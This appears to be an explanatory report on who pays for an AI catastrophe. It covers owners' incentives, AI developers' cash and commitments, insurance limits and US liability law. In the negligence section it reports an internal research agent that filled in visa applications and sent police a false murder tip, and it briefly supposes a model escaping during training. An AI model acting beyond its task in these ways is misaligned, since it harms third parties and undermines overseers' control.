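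The effect weakens quickly as owners become less diversified. An investor whose percentage stake in the developer was ten times its percentage stake in other companies would choose the slower plan only if a disaster cost those companies $80 trillion, more than the total harm. A founder may have most of their wealth in a single developer. Amazon and Google have more to lose than a venture fund because they have large businesses of their own, but they also earn more when Anthropic buys more computing power.

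Diversified shareholders may not have much say either. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but all the public shareholders together cannot outvote the founders. Even where small shareholders could win a vote, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales doubt that they would use it to prevent harm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes their argument that shareholders give weight to harm when they feel responsible for it, and that someone whose vote changes nothing feels little responsibility. Shareholders who would prefer a clean company may therefore still sell to a buyer who plans to make it dirtier and more profitable. Hart and Zingales think companies should serve everything their shareholders care about, which can include avoiding harm to others, instead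 of only raising the share price.

Investors and founders could also be harmed themselves. If $50 trillion of harm fell evenly on 8 billion people, each would lose about $6,000. That loss would be negligible to a founder who owned 1.4 percent of the developer and would gain $28 billion if the project succeeded. But money can't compensate shareholders for their own deaths, so someone who believed that a project had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would have a strong selfish reason to stop it.

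A founder's own risk of dying is a reason for caution, but it gets weaker as the perceived risk falls, and it reflects only one life. A founder might accept a 0.1 percent risk of death for billions of dollars, or for a chance to cure diseases. The same risk imposed on everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths. A founder may also believe that a rival would take the risk anyway, so holding back would seem to offer little protection.

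### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under its nonprofit's control and limited what investors and employees could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment would apply only after the investor had received $1 billion.

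The cap limited gains and left losses as they were. The owners in the worked gamble would reject the faster plan outright only if a cap held their total gain below about $10.5 billion. But any cap below about $1.59 trillion would make them prefer the slower plan, which is more likely to succeed. If they could gain at most $1 trillion, for example, the faster plan would be worth $0.94 trillion to them and the slower one nearly $1 trillion, because the extra profit from speed would go to someone else.

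A cap therefore matters most when investors expect to reach it. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that new caps were in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A cap of 100 times Microsoft's investment of about $13 billion would have allowed returns of $1.3 trillion, while a cap of nine times would have allowed $117 billion. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans*, *The Economist* later reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If that increase compounded, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times within ten years.

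*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* also points out that OpenAI's value had risen from perhaps $3 billion in 2019 to $300 billion, enough to bring the first investors to their cap. New share issues would have left them somewhat short of it, but they were probably nearing the point where more risk could gain them little. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock, so investors and employees could again profit without limit from the most extreme successes.

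The cap assigned any profits above it to the nonprofit, whose claim paid off only after an extraordinary success and was therefore even more like an option than the investors' shares. A nonprofit that cared only about money would have had a strong incentive to gamble, so the arrangement depended on a board that put safety first and had the power to insist on it. OpenAI tried to protect that power by allowing only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes and barring those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the 2023 crisis, those rules did little to protect the board's power when employees and Microsoft opposed it.

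### Anthropic's trust, founder vote and pledges

Anthropic does not cap profits and instead gives some power to people who do not share in them. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. The trust's special share pays nothing, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

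A trustee with no shares gains nothing when the company takes a profitable risk, so the option payoff does not influence the trustee's decision. But the trustee does not pay for the harm from a bad decision. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the trust's rules allow lawsuits by the company and by large, long-term stockholders, who would presumably not sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable. The trust also acts by choosing directors, which could be too slow to stop a particular release.

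The independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is hard to judge because its governing agreement is not public, as loops (2026) observes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Before the public offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees, who have some of the largest personal gains at stake, can still do so together.

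The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters and also pays nothing. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it. Their control prevents a hostile takeover and lets them accept lower profits for safety without fear of losing a shareholder vote. It would also let them make a reckless decision, so its value depends on what the founders want.

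Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they could give away 98 percent and keep their say over the controlling vote. In the worked example, choosing the faster plan is worth about $5.5 billion to a founder with 1.4 percent of the company. Giving away 80 percent of those shares would reduce the founder's gain to about $1.1 billion.

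The pledge shrinks the founder's gains and losses in the same proportion, so a gamble that was profitable before remains profitable. But it makes money less important relative to things the founder cannot give away, such as reputation and survival. This effect is smaller if the founder expects the donated shares to fund very valuable work, because the founder then has almost as much reason as before to want their price to rise.

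## How much could the leading AI developers pay after a catastrophe?

The leading AI developers could pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, and the largest technology companies could probably pay for one costing several hundred billion. None of them could cover the full cost of a million deaths. A developer's stock market value is a poor guide to what its victims would collect. Anthropic's shares were worth up to $1.7 trillion after their first day of trading, but the company had only about $200 billion in cash and owned little else that anyone could easily sell.

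A developer's payable assets are what victims could collect from it after a disaster, including insurance. Its equity at risk is the market value that shareholders would lose if it failed, whether or not victims could collect any of it. Payable assets determine how much compensation victims get, while equity at risk affects how much the owners want to avoid the disaster.

### The technology giants

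Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta develop AI inside much larger businesses. The table combines their published accounts for the end of December 2025 with their market values at that time.

| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Net assets | Long-term debt | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127 billion | $415 billion | $47 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| Microsoft | $89 billion | $391 billion | about $40 billion | $3.6 trillion |
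| Meta | $82 billion | $217 billion | $59 billion | $1.7 trillion |

A company's net assets, the book value of everything it owns minus everything it owes, can overstate what victims would get. About $120 billion of Microsoft's net assets is goodwill, an accounting entry for the premium it paid when it bought other companies, and goodwill can't be sold on its own. Data centers and chips can be sold, but they would fetch less in a hurried sale, especially if an AI disaster had just reduced demand for them.

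Net assets can also understate what a very large company could pay, because they leave out future profits. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025 and Meta earned about $60 billion. Suppose one of Alphabet's models caused $500 billion of harm, more than the company's net assets. If people kept using its search engine and watching YouTube, Alphabet could still borrow against future profits or sell new shares. It could probably pay in full over several years if the parent company, and not just a subsidiary, owed the damages.

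### Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Mistral

Developers whose main business is AI have fewer other resources to pay damages with. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, is a partial exception because it also earns money from rockets and satellites. Mistral, a French company, is much smaller than the others and publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download and run them.

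| Developer | Cash, or money most recently raised | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $200 billion in cash (November 2026) | $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | $122 billion in investors' commitments (March 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| SpaceX, with xAI | $85.7 billion from selling shares (June 2026) | about $2 trillion (June 2026) |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion from investors (September 2025) | €11.7 billion (September 2025) |

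The figures for OpenAI and Mistral come from their own funding announcements, and the amount SpaceX raised comes from Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The same article reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, probably in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't see how much of its $122 billion it has received or how much it has spent. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that by June 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

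SpaceX's market value is inferred from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), in which Tully expected Anthropic to start trading at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion and ranked only SpaceX's debut higher.

Anthropic's finances are much easier to see, because it had to publish them before selling shares. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in late May. Mowshowitz puts the figure at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised in total. They may have counted different investments.

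Either amount is enormous for a company founded in 2021. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX therefore had less cash, although Microsoft and Meta own far more in total.

The stock market debut in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Adding that to the earlier cash gives $203 billion to $212 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the banks charged fees and Anthropic said in its prospectus that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. The hypothetical developer with $200 billion in the earlier examples is therefore about as rich as Anthropic is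 now.

Besides its cash, Anthropic owns little that could be sold to pay victims. It rents most of its computing power, and Tully found that the company spent just $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026. Its most valuable assets are its models and the knowledge of its staff. A rival might normally pay a lot for a model, but perhaps not for one that had just caused a catastrophe, and a government might forbid the sale. Staff could also leave and take their knowledge with them.

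### Commitments that compete with victims

Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it has. By Mowshowitz's count, its October prospectus showed roughly $800 billion of commitments for computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended version a week later raised the total for purchases and leases to $895.4 billion. The payments stretch over about two decades. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing, bringing the total to more than $1 trillion.

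Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue. OpenAI may have promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

These commitments reduce what victims could collect in two ways. First, the cash may be gone before a disaster happens. Anthropic raised the money to spend on computing power, and Tully says the company will need all of its reserves and more. If it spends $150 billion on rented computers over the next few years and doesn't earn the money back, a later disaster would leave victims with $50 billion to collect from instead of $200 billion. Anthropic has started to buy some chips instead of renting them, and those could be sold to pay victims, but AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

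The commitments also create creditors who would compete with accident victims for the company's money. A bankrupt American company can usually abandon a long-term contract, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses. That claim is generally unsecured, so it ranks equally with the victims' claims. The supplier can't claim the full price if it can rent the same computers to someone else, and the law caps what landlords can claim for broken building leases.

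Tully examined seven of Anthropic's contracts, worth $630 billion in total, and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion. Suppose Anthropic has $200 billion, causes $100 billion of harm and then goes out of business. If its suppliers can rent out all the unused computers at the old price, they have no claim and the victims are paid in full. If the suppliers can get only half the old price, they claim the other half, about $220 billion. Total claims are then about $320 billion, so the victims get about 62 cents on the dollar.

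If demand for AI collapsed after the disaster and nobody wanted the computers, the suppliers would claim the whole $441 billion and the victims would get 37 cents on the dollar. A disaster that frightened people away from AI in general would therefore leave victims with less compensation than an equally harmful one that hurt only Anthropic's reputation.

The suppliers' claims matter less when the harm is larger. After a $1 trillion disaster, $220 billion of claims from suppliers would reduce the victims' recovery from 20 cents on the dollar to 16.

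### Why insurance adds little

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for large AI-related harms (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

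The size of the insurance industry supports this warning, even though companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Insurers protect themselves against very large losses by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers had a total of about $735 billion of capital in mid-2025. A single $1 trillion claim would exhaust that capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and all other reinsured losses.

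Developers' insurance cover seems to be tiny in comparison. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would add less than one percent to payable assets of $100 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that matter most here.

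In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurers did not pay the whole amount. This shows that a developer can't count on its insurers to fully cover even a claim worth about one percent of Anthropic's current cash. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's policies have low limits, since insurers may have refused to pay for deliberate copying.

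Sellers also found that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. AI companies usually make such promises to protect their customers from copyright lawsuits. If a promise were broad enough to cover accidents, a customer whose use of Claude had injured people could pass the injured people's claims on to Anthropic. That would help the customer, and perhaps the people it had injured, but it would not increase the total money available to pay everyone's claims.

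### Why a trillion-dollar company does not have a trillion dollars

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It reflects the profits investors expect, and those expectations can change within hours. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at about $97.

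Reports differ on what the closing price implied. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) apparently counts only existing shares. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) uses a fully diluted valuation, which also counts shares that employees and lenders can still acquire, and values the company at up to $1.4 trillion at a price of $78. The same number of shares at $97 would be worth about $1.7 trillion. Although nothing had gone wrong with the company's models, its diluted value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and the close, which is more than all of its cash.

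A catastrophe would reduce the share price far more, just when the company needed money. About $1.5 trillion of the $1.7 trillion depends on future sales. If customers left or governments banned its models, most of that value would disappear before victims could claim it.

Payable assets can still be larger than a company's cash if enough of its business survives. Suppose Anthropic has $200 billion in cash and owes victims $300 billion, but investors think its business would be worth $400 billion without the debt. It could then sell new shares, pay the victims in full and keep operating. If the business were worth only $50 billion, the company would be bankrupt, but the victims could take over its cash and business, worth $250 billion in total. If the business were worth nothing, they would get $200 billion. These figures ignore the suppliers, who would also have claims if Anthropic broke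 its contracts.

The oil company BP survived a huge liability in this way. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP's share price fell by about half in just over two months. But drivers still needed fuel, BP had other oil fields to sell, and it had earned about $17 billion the year before. A $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states also let it spread many of the payments over as long as 18 years. By January 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion.

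An AI developer might find this harder. The spill came from one well, and BP's other wells kept producing. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so if the model itself were dangerous, the developer might have to withdraw its main product everywhere at once. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are more like BP because most of their profits come from other products.

Developers' assets are also connected. Alphabet has a large stake in Anthropic through Google, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. If a disaster caused the value of AI companies to crash, Alphabet and Microsoft would become poorer even if they had nothing to do with the disaster. If one of their own models caused it, the crash could reduce the assets they had available to pay damages just as their liabilities grew.

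### How the money compares with past disasters

Four past disasters give a sense of scale. Only the first was the fault of a company that had to pay for it.

| Harm | Approximate cost | Who could pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | $65 billion | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic; OpenAI and SpaceX if they still have most of the money they raised |
| Hurricane Katrina | $200 billion in today's prices | Alphabet and Microsoft, probably Meta, and Anthropic only in favorable circumstances |
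| One million deaths | $13.7 trillion | nobody |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | nobody |

A bill as large as the one for Deepwater Horizon would take about a third of Anthropic's cash. It would take half of Alphabet's and most of Meta's, but both companies could replace the money with about a year's profit or less. It is less certain that SpaceX and OpenAI could pay, since each may already have spent much of what it raised. Mistral could not pay even a tenth of the bill.

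Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005. The US weather agency, NOAA, estimates that it caused $125 billion of damage, or about $200 billion in today's prices. That excludes the value of lives lost. NOAA's National Hurricane Center counts 1,392 deaths, which would add about $19 billion at the government's official value of a life for road safety.

Anthropic has almost exactly enough cash to pay for a catastrophe as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but only if it hasn't spent the money and its suppliers make no claims on it. Alphabet and Microsoft have many more assets they could sell or borrow against. Meta's net assets are barely larger than the bill, though it could probably pay over several years if its advertising business survived. OpenAI and SpaceX would have to raise a lot of new money, and SpaceX would have a better chance because its rockets and satellites would still bring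 in revenue.

A million deaths would cost far more than any of these companies could pay. In its guidance for 2024, the US Department of Transportation values a life at $13.7 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, Anthropic's $200 billion would cover about 15,000 deaths, and Alphabet's net assets about 30,000.

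Courts do not use this value to set damages, and they often award less. The fund Congress created after the September 11 attacks paid an average of just over $2 million for each person killed. At that rate, a million deaths would still cost $2 trillion, ten times Anthropic's cash. Alphabet or Microsoft might come close to paying that, but only if it kept more than half of its market value after the disaster and nearly all of what remained went to the victims. If damages are well below the value people put on their own lives, a developer can pay every claim in full and still leave some losses uncompensated.

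Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Nearly half of that, about $7.6 trillion, was lost economic output. The rest was the cost of early deaths, lasting illness and worse mental health. They assumed 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million. U.S. deaths later passed a million, and valuing just the original 625,000 at the Transportation Department's higher figure would add about $4 trillion to the total.

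Excluding Mistral, the cash and newly raised money in the two tables above total about $700 billion. If the six companies pooled it, they could pay about 5 percent of the cost of a million deaths and a slightly smaller share of the pandemic's cost. The rest would go uncovered unless the giants' other businesses survived and could contribute. Even the six companies' total market value on those dates, about $13 trillion, was slightly less than the cost of a million deaths.

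### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout concluded from the frontier developers' mid-2025 finances that a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt the start-ups but not the technology giants. That liability would have been about seventeen times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025, which was $1.16 billion.

Twenty billion dollars is now a tenth of Anthropic's cash and less than four months of its revenue. Anthropic would have to pay it from reserves, since the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. That loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

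Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion liability even if many customers left. If its quarterly sales fell by half and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and its remaining $180 billion would last almost five years. The money would run out sooner than that because Anthropic's costs will rise as new computing contracts begin. Williams notes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. The greatest danger from a modest disaster may therefore be that growth stops, because the contracts Anthropic cannot cancel commit it to paying far more than the damages.

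OpenAI would probably pass the test too, if it has received most of the $122 billion and still has a good part of it. xAI would probably pass as well, because although it was a separate start-up in mid-2025, it now belongs to a company that has raised $85.7 billion. Mistral would fail because the liability is larger than its market value.

A liability of about $200 billion would now probably bankrupt OpenAI and could bankrupt Anthropic. Alphabet and Microsoft would survive, Meta probably would, and SpaceX might. In mid-2025, a liability of $20 billion would have divided the companies in roughly the same way.

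This tenfold rise makes victims of a medium-sized disaster much more likely to be compensated than they were in 2025. It may have done less to increase safety spending. In the earlier worked example, the shortfall in spending on care depended on the ratio of the harm to the developer's assets. If the worst harm a model could do has also grown tenfold since mid-2025, that ratio has not changed. Nobody has measured how fast the potential harm is growing, but the models have become more capable and far more people use them.

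Anthropic now passes the test mostly because it raised money from investors, and it could fail again once it has spent that money. A test based on one date is weak evidence of whether a company could pay for a disaster several years later.

### What the owners would lose

Victims could collect about $200 billion from Anthropic, but its shareholders could lose $1.7 trillion. Shareholders who want to protect the value of their shares therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than Anthropic's assets alone would suggest.

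In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, the best level of safety spending was $2.3 billion, but a developer that could lose only $200 billion spent $0.69 billion. If its owners expected the disaster to destroy $1.7 trillion of share value, they would want it to spend $2.8 billion, which is more than the best level.

The incentive is still too weak for a larger disaster. If the harm were $13.7 trillion, the best level of spending would be $4.9 billion, but the owners would still want to spend only $2.8 billion. The remaining risk would be about eight times what it should be, compared with nearly seventy times if the owners had only $200 billion at stake. Future profits therefore close much of the gap in this example, but not all of it.

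Shareholders can lose the value of their equity even if no court holds the company liable. If people merely suspected that a developer's model had caused a disaster, customers might leave and the share price might collapse years before any trial. The risk of losing equity can therefore encourage care even when victims could never prove their claims.

But $1.7 trillion is the most that Anthropic's shareholders could lose, and many disasters would cost them less. BP's share price fell by half. If a disaster halved Anthropic's value, its owners would lose about $0.85 trillion. In the $1 trillion example, they would want $2.1 billion of safety spending, slightly below the ideal. They would lose almost nothing if nobody could trace the disaster to their company.

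A high valuation can also encourage risk. Investors value Anthropic at $1.7 trillion because they expect it to grow very quickly, and a long delay for safety testing might lower that value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Owners may prefer a small chance of losing everything to the certain loss from a delay, as in the earlier choice between a faster and a slower plan.

A disaster at one AI developer would also harm its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the whole nuclear industry lost public trust. If an accident at one developer would halve the value of every other AI company, that developer's owners would ignore that loss unless they also held shares in the other companies.

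Even the equity in a small developer is tiny compared with the harm it could cause. Mistral's owners had about €11.7 billion to lose at its September 2025 valuation, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic's shareholders have at stake. If a company of that size released a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the harm could be as large as if Anthropic had released it. A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot recall the copies, so the danger could outlast the company and its money.

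## Whom can victims sue, and how much can they recover under present law?

Victims of an AI disaster can sue the developer and anyone else whose own wrongdoing contributed to their injuries, but they can rarely make shareholders pay. Suppose a small startup makes a coding app that runs on a frontier developer's model, and a criminal uses the app to write a computer worm that shuts down hospitals across the United States. Patients die, hospitals lose equipment and data, and other businesses lose sales. The total harm is $400 billion, and the developer has $200 billion that victims could collect.

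### Proving negligence

The family of a patient who died would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death. The criminal's involvement makes this harder, because a deliberate crime usually breaks the legal link between a company's carelessness and the injury if the company could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to find misuse of AI foreseeable, partly because the developers themselves warn about it. Other courts may refuse to hear such claims, as some have done when victims of shootings sued gun makers. Each state has its own tort law, so victims of the same worm could have a valid claim in some states but not in others.

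To prove negligence, the family could point to safety practices that other developers follow. Courts treat a failure to meet industry standards, or a breach of a safety law, as strong evidence of negligence. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo warns that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to show.

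Causation may be the hardest element for victims to prove. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. If they identify the model, they must still show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The developer could reply that the criminal would otherwise have downloaded a free model and used it to write the same worm. This defense gets stronger as freely available models get better at hacking.

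Victims can sometimes prove fault without explaining what happened inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to go further. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, the victim could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. This would help victims most when a model misbehaves by itself, and less when it writes a computer worm at a criminal's request.

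The chain of causation is shortest when a developer's own agent does the damage. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had started filling in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither act did much harm. If a similar agent had released the worm, the developer would have no criminal, startup or customer to blame.

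### Claims that don't require proof of carelessness

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. A claim about a product's design usually depends on whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless, even though this liability is often described as strict. The worm's victims would argue that the model was defective because it lacked effective safeguards.

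Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her son, who had been using its chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, so more rulings should follow.

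Product liability is also a poor fit for some AI accidents. A developer that is still testing a model internally has not sold it to anyone, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the doctrine's limits.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would help victims more, because they would not have to prove a defect either. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how unusual it is. Few companies train frontier models and the risks may be very large, so the doctrine could apply. But courts usually don't apply it to an object that has left the maker's control, and Calo thinks judges who see AI as useful are unlikely to apply it to developers. The doctrine therefore seems more likely to help victims when a model escapes during training than when a criminal uses one after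 release.

### Losses that nobody has to pay for

Some victims have no claim even if the developer was plainly careless. Suppose $100 billion of the $400 billion is lost sales at businesses whose own computers the worm never touched. American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses like these. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from shops that had lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, because the leak had not damaged the shops' property. Ramakrishnan would let people recover financial losses when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

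That leaves $300 billion. The developer might owe less because other people were also at fault. In some states a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and the jury can assign a share to a criminal who will never pay. If the jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the criminal, 10 percent to the startup and 40 percent to the developer, the developer would owe $120 billion. It could pay this in full and survive, although the worm had done $400 billion of harm. Other states would make the developer pay the whole $300 billion and let it try to recover some of that from the criminal and the startup.

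Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair. The $1 trillion that a developer owes for a $1 trillion disaster in the worked examples is therefore close to the most that courts would award for the victims' losses.

Customers may have given up some of their rights by contract, because developers' terms of service commonly cap what a customer can claim or send disputes to private arbitration. Those terms would bind the startup but not a hospital patient who had never dealt with the developer.

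Suppose the courts do order the developer to pay the full $300 billion. It has $200 billion and no other creditors, so victims collect 67 cents on the dollar and need someone else to pay the remaining $100 billion. The startup is too small to pay much of that.

### Piercing the corporate veil

To collect from shareholders, victims would normally have to pierce the corporate veil. The test varies by state but usually has two parts. First, victims must show that the shareholder and the company were not separate in practice. Typical evidence is that the shareholder mixed the company's money with their own, ignored its formal procedures, or gave it far too little capital for its business. Second, victims must show that treating the two as separate would allow a fraud or a serious injustice. The company's inability to pay victims is not enough by itself, since limited liability allows that outcome.

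A company's owner can avoid personal liability even if the company carries little insurance. In the well-known New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. The judges reasoned that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

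In a 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases, Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in about 40 percent, but never held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. Every successful case involved a company with few owners or a subsidiary with a corporate parent. Victims succeeded in about 31 percent of tort cases, while lenders and other business partners succeeded in about 42 percent of contract cases. This seems backwards, because business partners could have protected themselves. Weak claims often settle or never reach court, so these percentages don't measure a new claim's chance of success.

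The public shareholders of Anthropic or Alphabet are therefore safe under present law. An index fund doesn't mix its money with Anthropic's or run the company. A company with $200 billion is also hard to call undercapitalized, unless a court compares its capital with the worst harm its models could do. No court seems to have accepted that argument for a company of this size.

### When a parent company pays

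A parent company is a shareholder, so limited liability normally protects it from its subsidiary's debts. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) is the leading case on the exceptions. A subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had polluted the ground around a chemical plant in Michigan, and the federal government wanted CPC to pay for the cleanup.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that a parent company could be liable in two ways. The government could pierce the corporate veil, which would make the parent liable for what the subsidiary had done, or it could show that the parent had itself operated the polluting plant, which would make the parent liable for its own conduct. To count as operating the plant, the parent had to manage or direct the work that involved pollution, not just own the subsidiary, appoint its directors and watch its budget.

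People often hold jobs at both the parent and the subsidiary. The Court presumed that such a person acts for the subsidiary when making decisions about it. But one CPC manager played a large part in the subsidiary's environmental affairs without holding a job there, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he did. The ruling changed the risks parents faced in some parts of the country, which later let economists study its effect on pollution.

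*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution law, but courts apply similar reasoning in tort cases. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), a fire killed two workers at an Illinois refinery, and their families blamed budget cuts that the refinery's parent company had imposed. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it specifically directs a subsidiary's cost-cutting, goes beyond an owner's normal control, and could foresee the injuries. A parent that ordered its AI subsidiary to halve its testing budget and release a model by June could face the same argument.

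These rules give a parent company a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. A parent that sets a revenue target and asks no questions about safety is harder to sue than one whose own experts review every release. That is unfortunate if the experts would have made releases safer.

### Officers and directors

Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own torts. An officer who personally approves a careless release can be liable along with the company, even if approving releases is part of their job. California, where several frontier developers are based, applies the same rule to directors. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a housing association made a resident take down lights she had put up after a burglary. An intruder then attacked her in the dark. The state's supreme court let her sue the directors personally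 for their part in the decision.

The victims would need evidence of what particular people knew and did, because holding a senior position isn't enough to make someone liable. If the chief executive read a report that the model could write dangerous computer worms and then released the model without safeguards, the victims might have a case against that executive.

Even a successful claim against an officer would add little to what victims recover. An Anthropic founder might have $20 billion on paper, but most of it is in Anthropic shares, which would be worth little by the time victims needed the money. The insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers typically excludes bodily injury. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing mentions the rising cost of this insurance. The possibility of personal ruin could still make an executive more careful, especially one who has sold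 shares and has other wealth to lose.

Directors can also owe money to the company itself. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to oversee a serious risk. If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee can bring that claim and use the money to pay victims. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled a claim of this kind in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. That settlement was large for such a case, but it would cover less than a thousandth of the worm's $300 billion.

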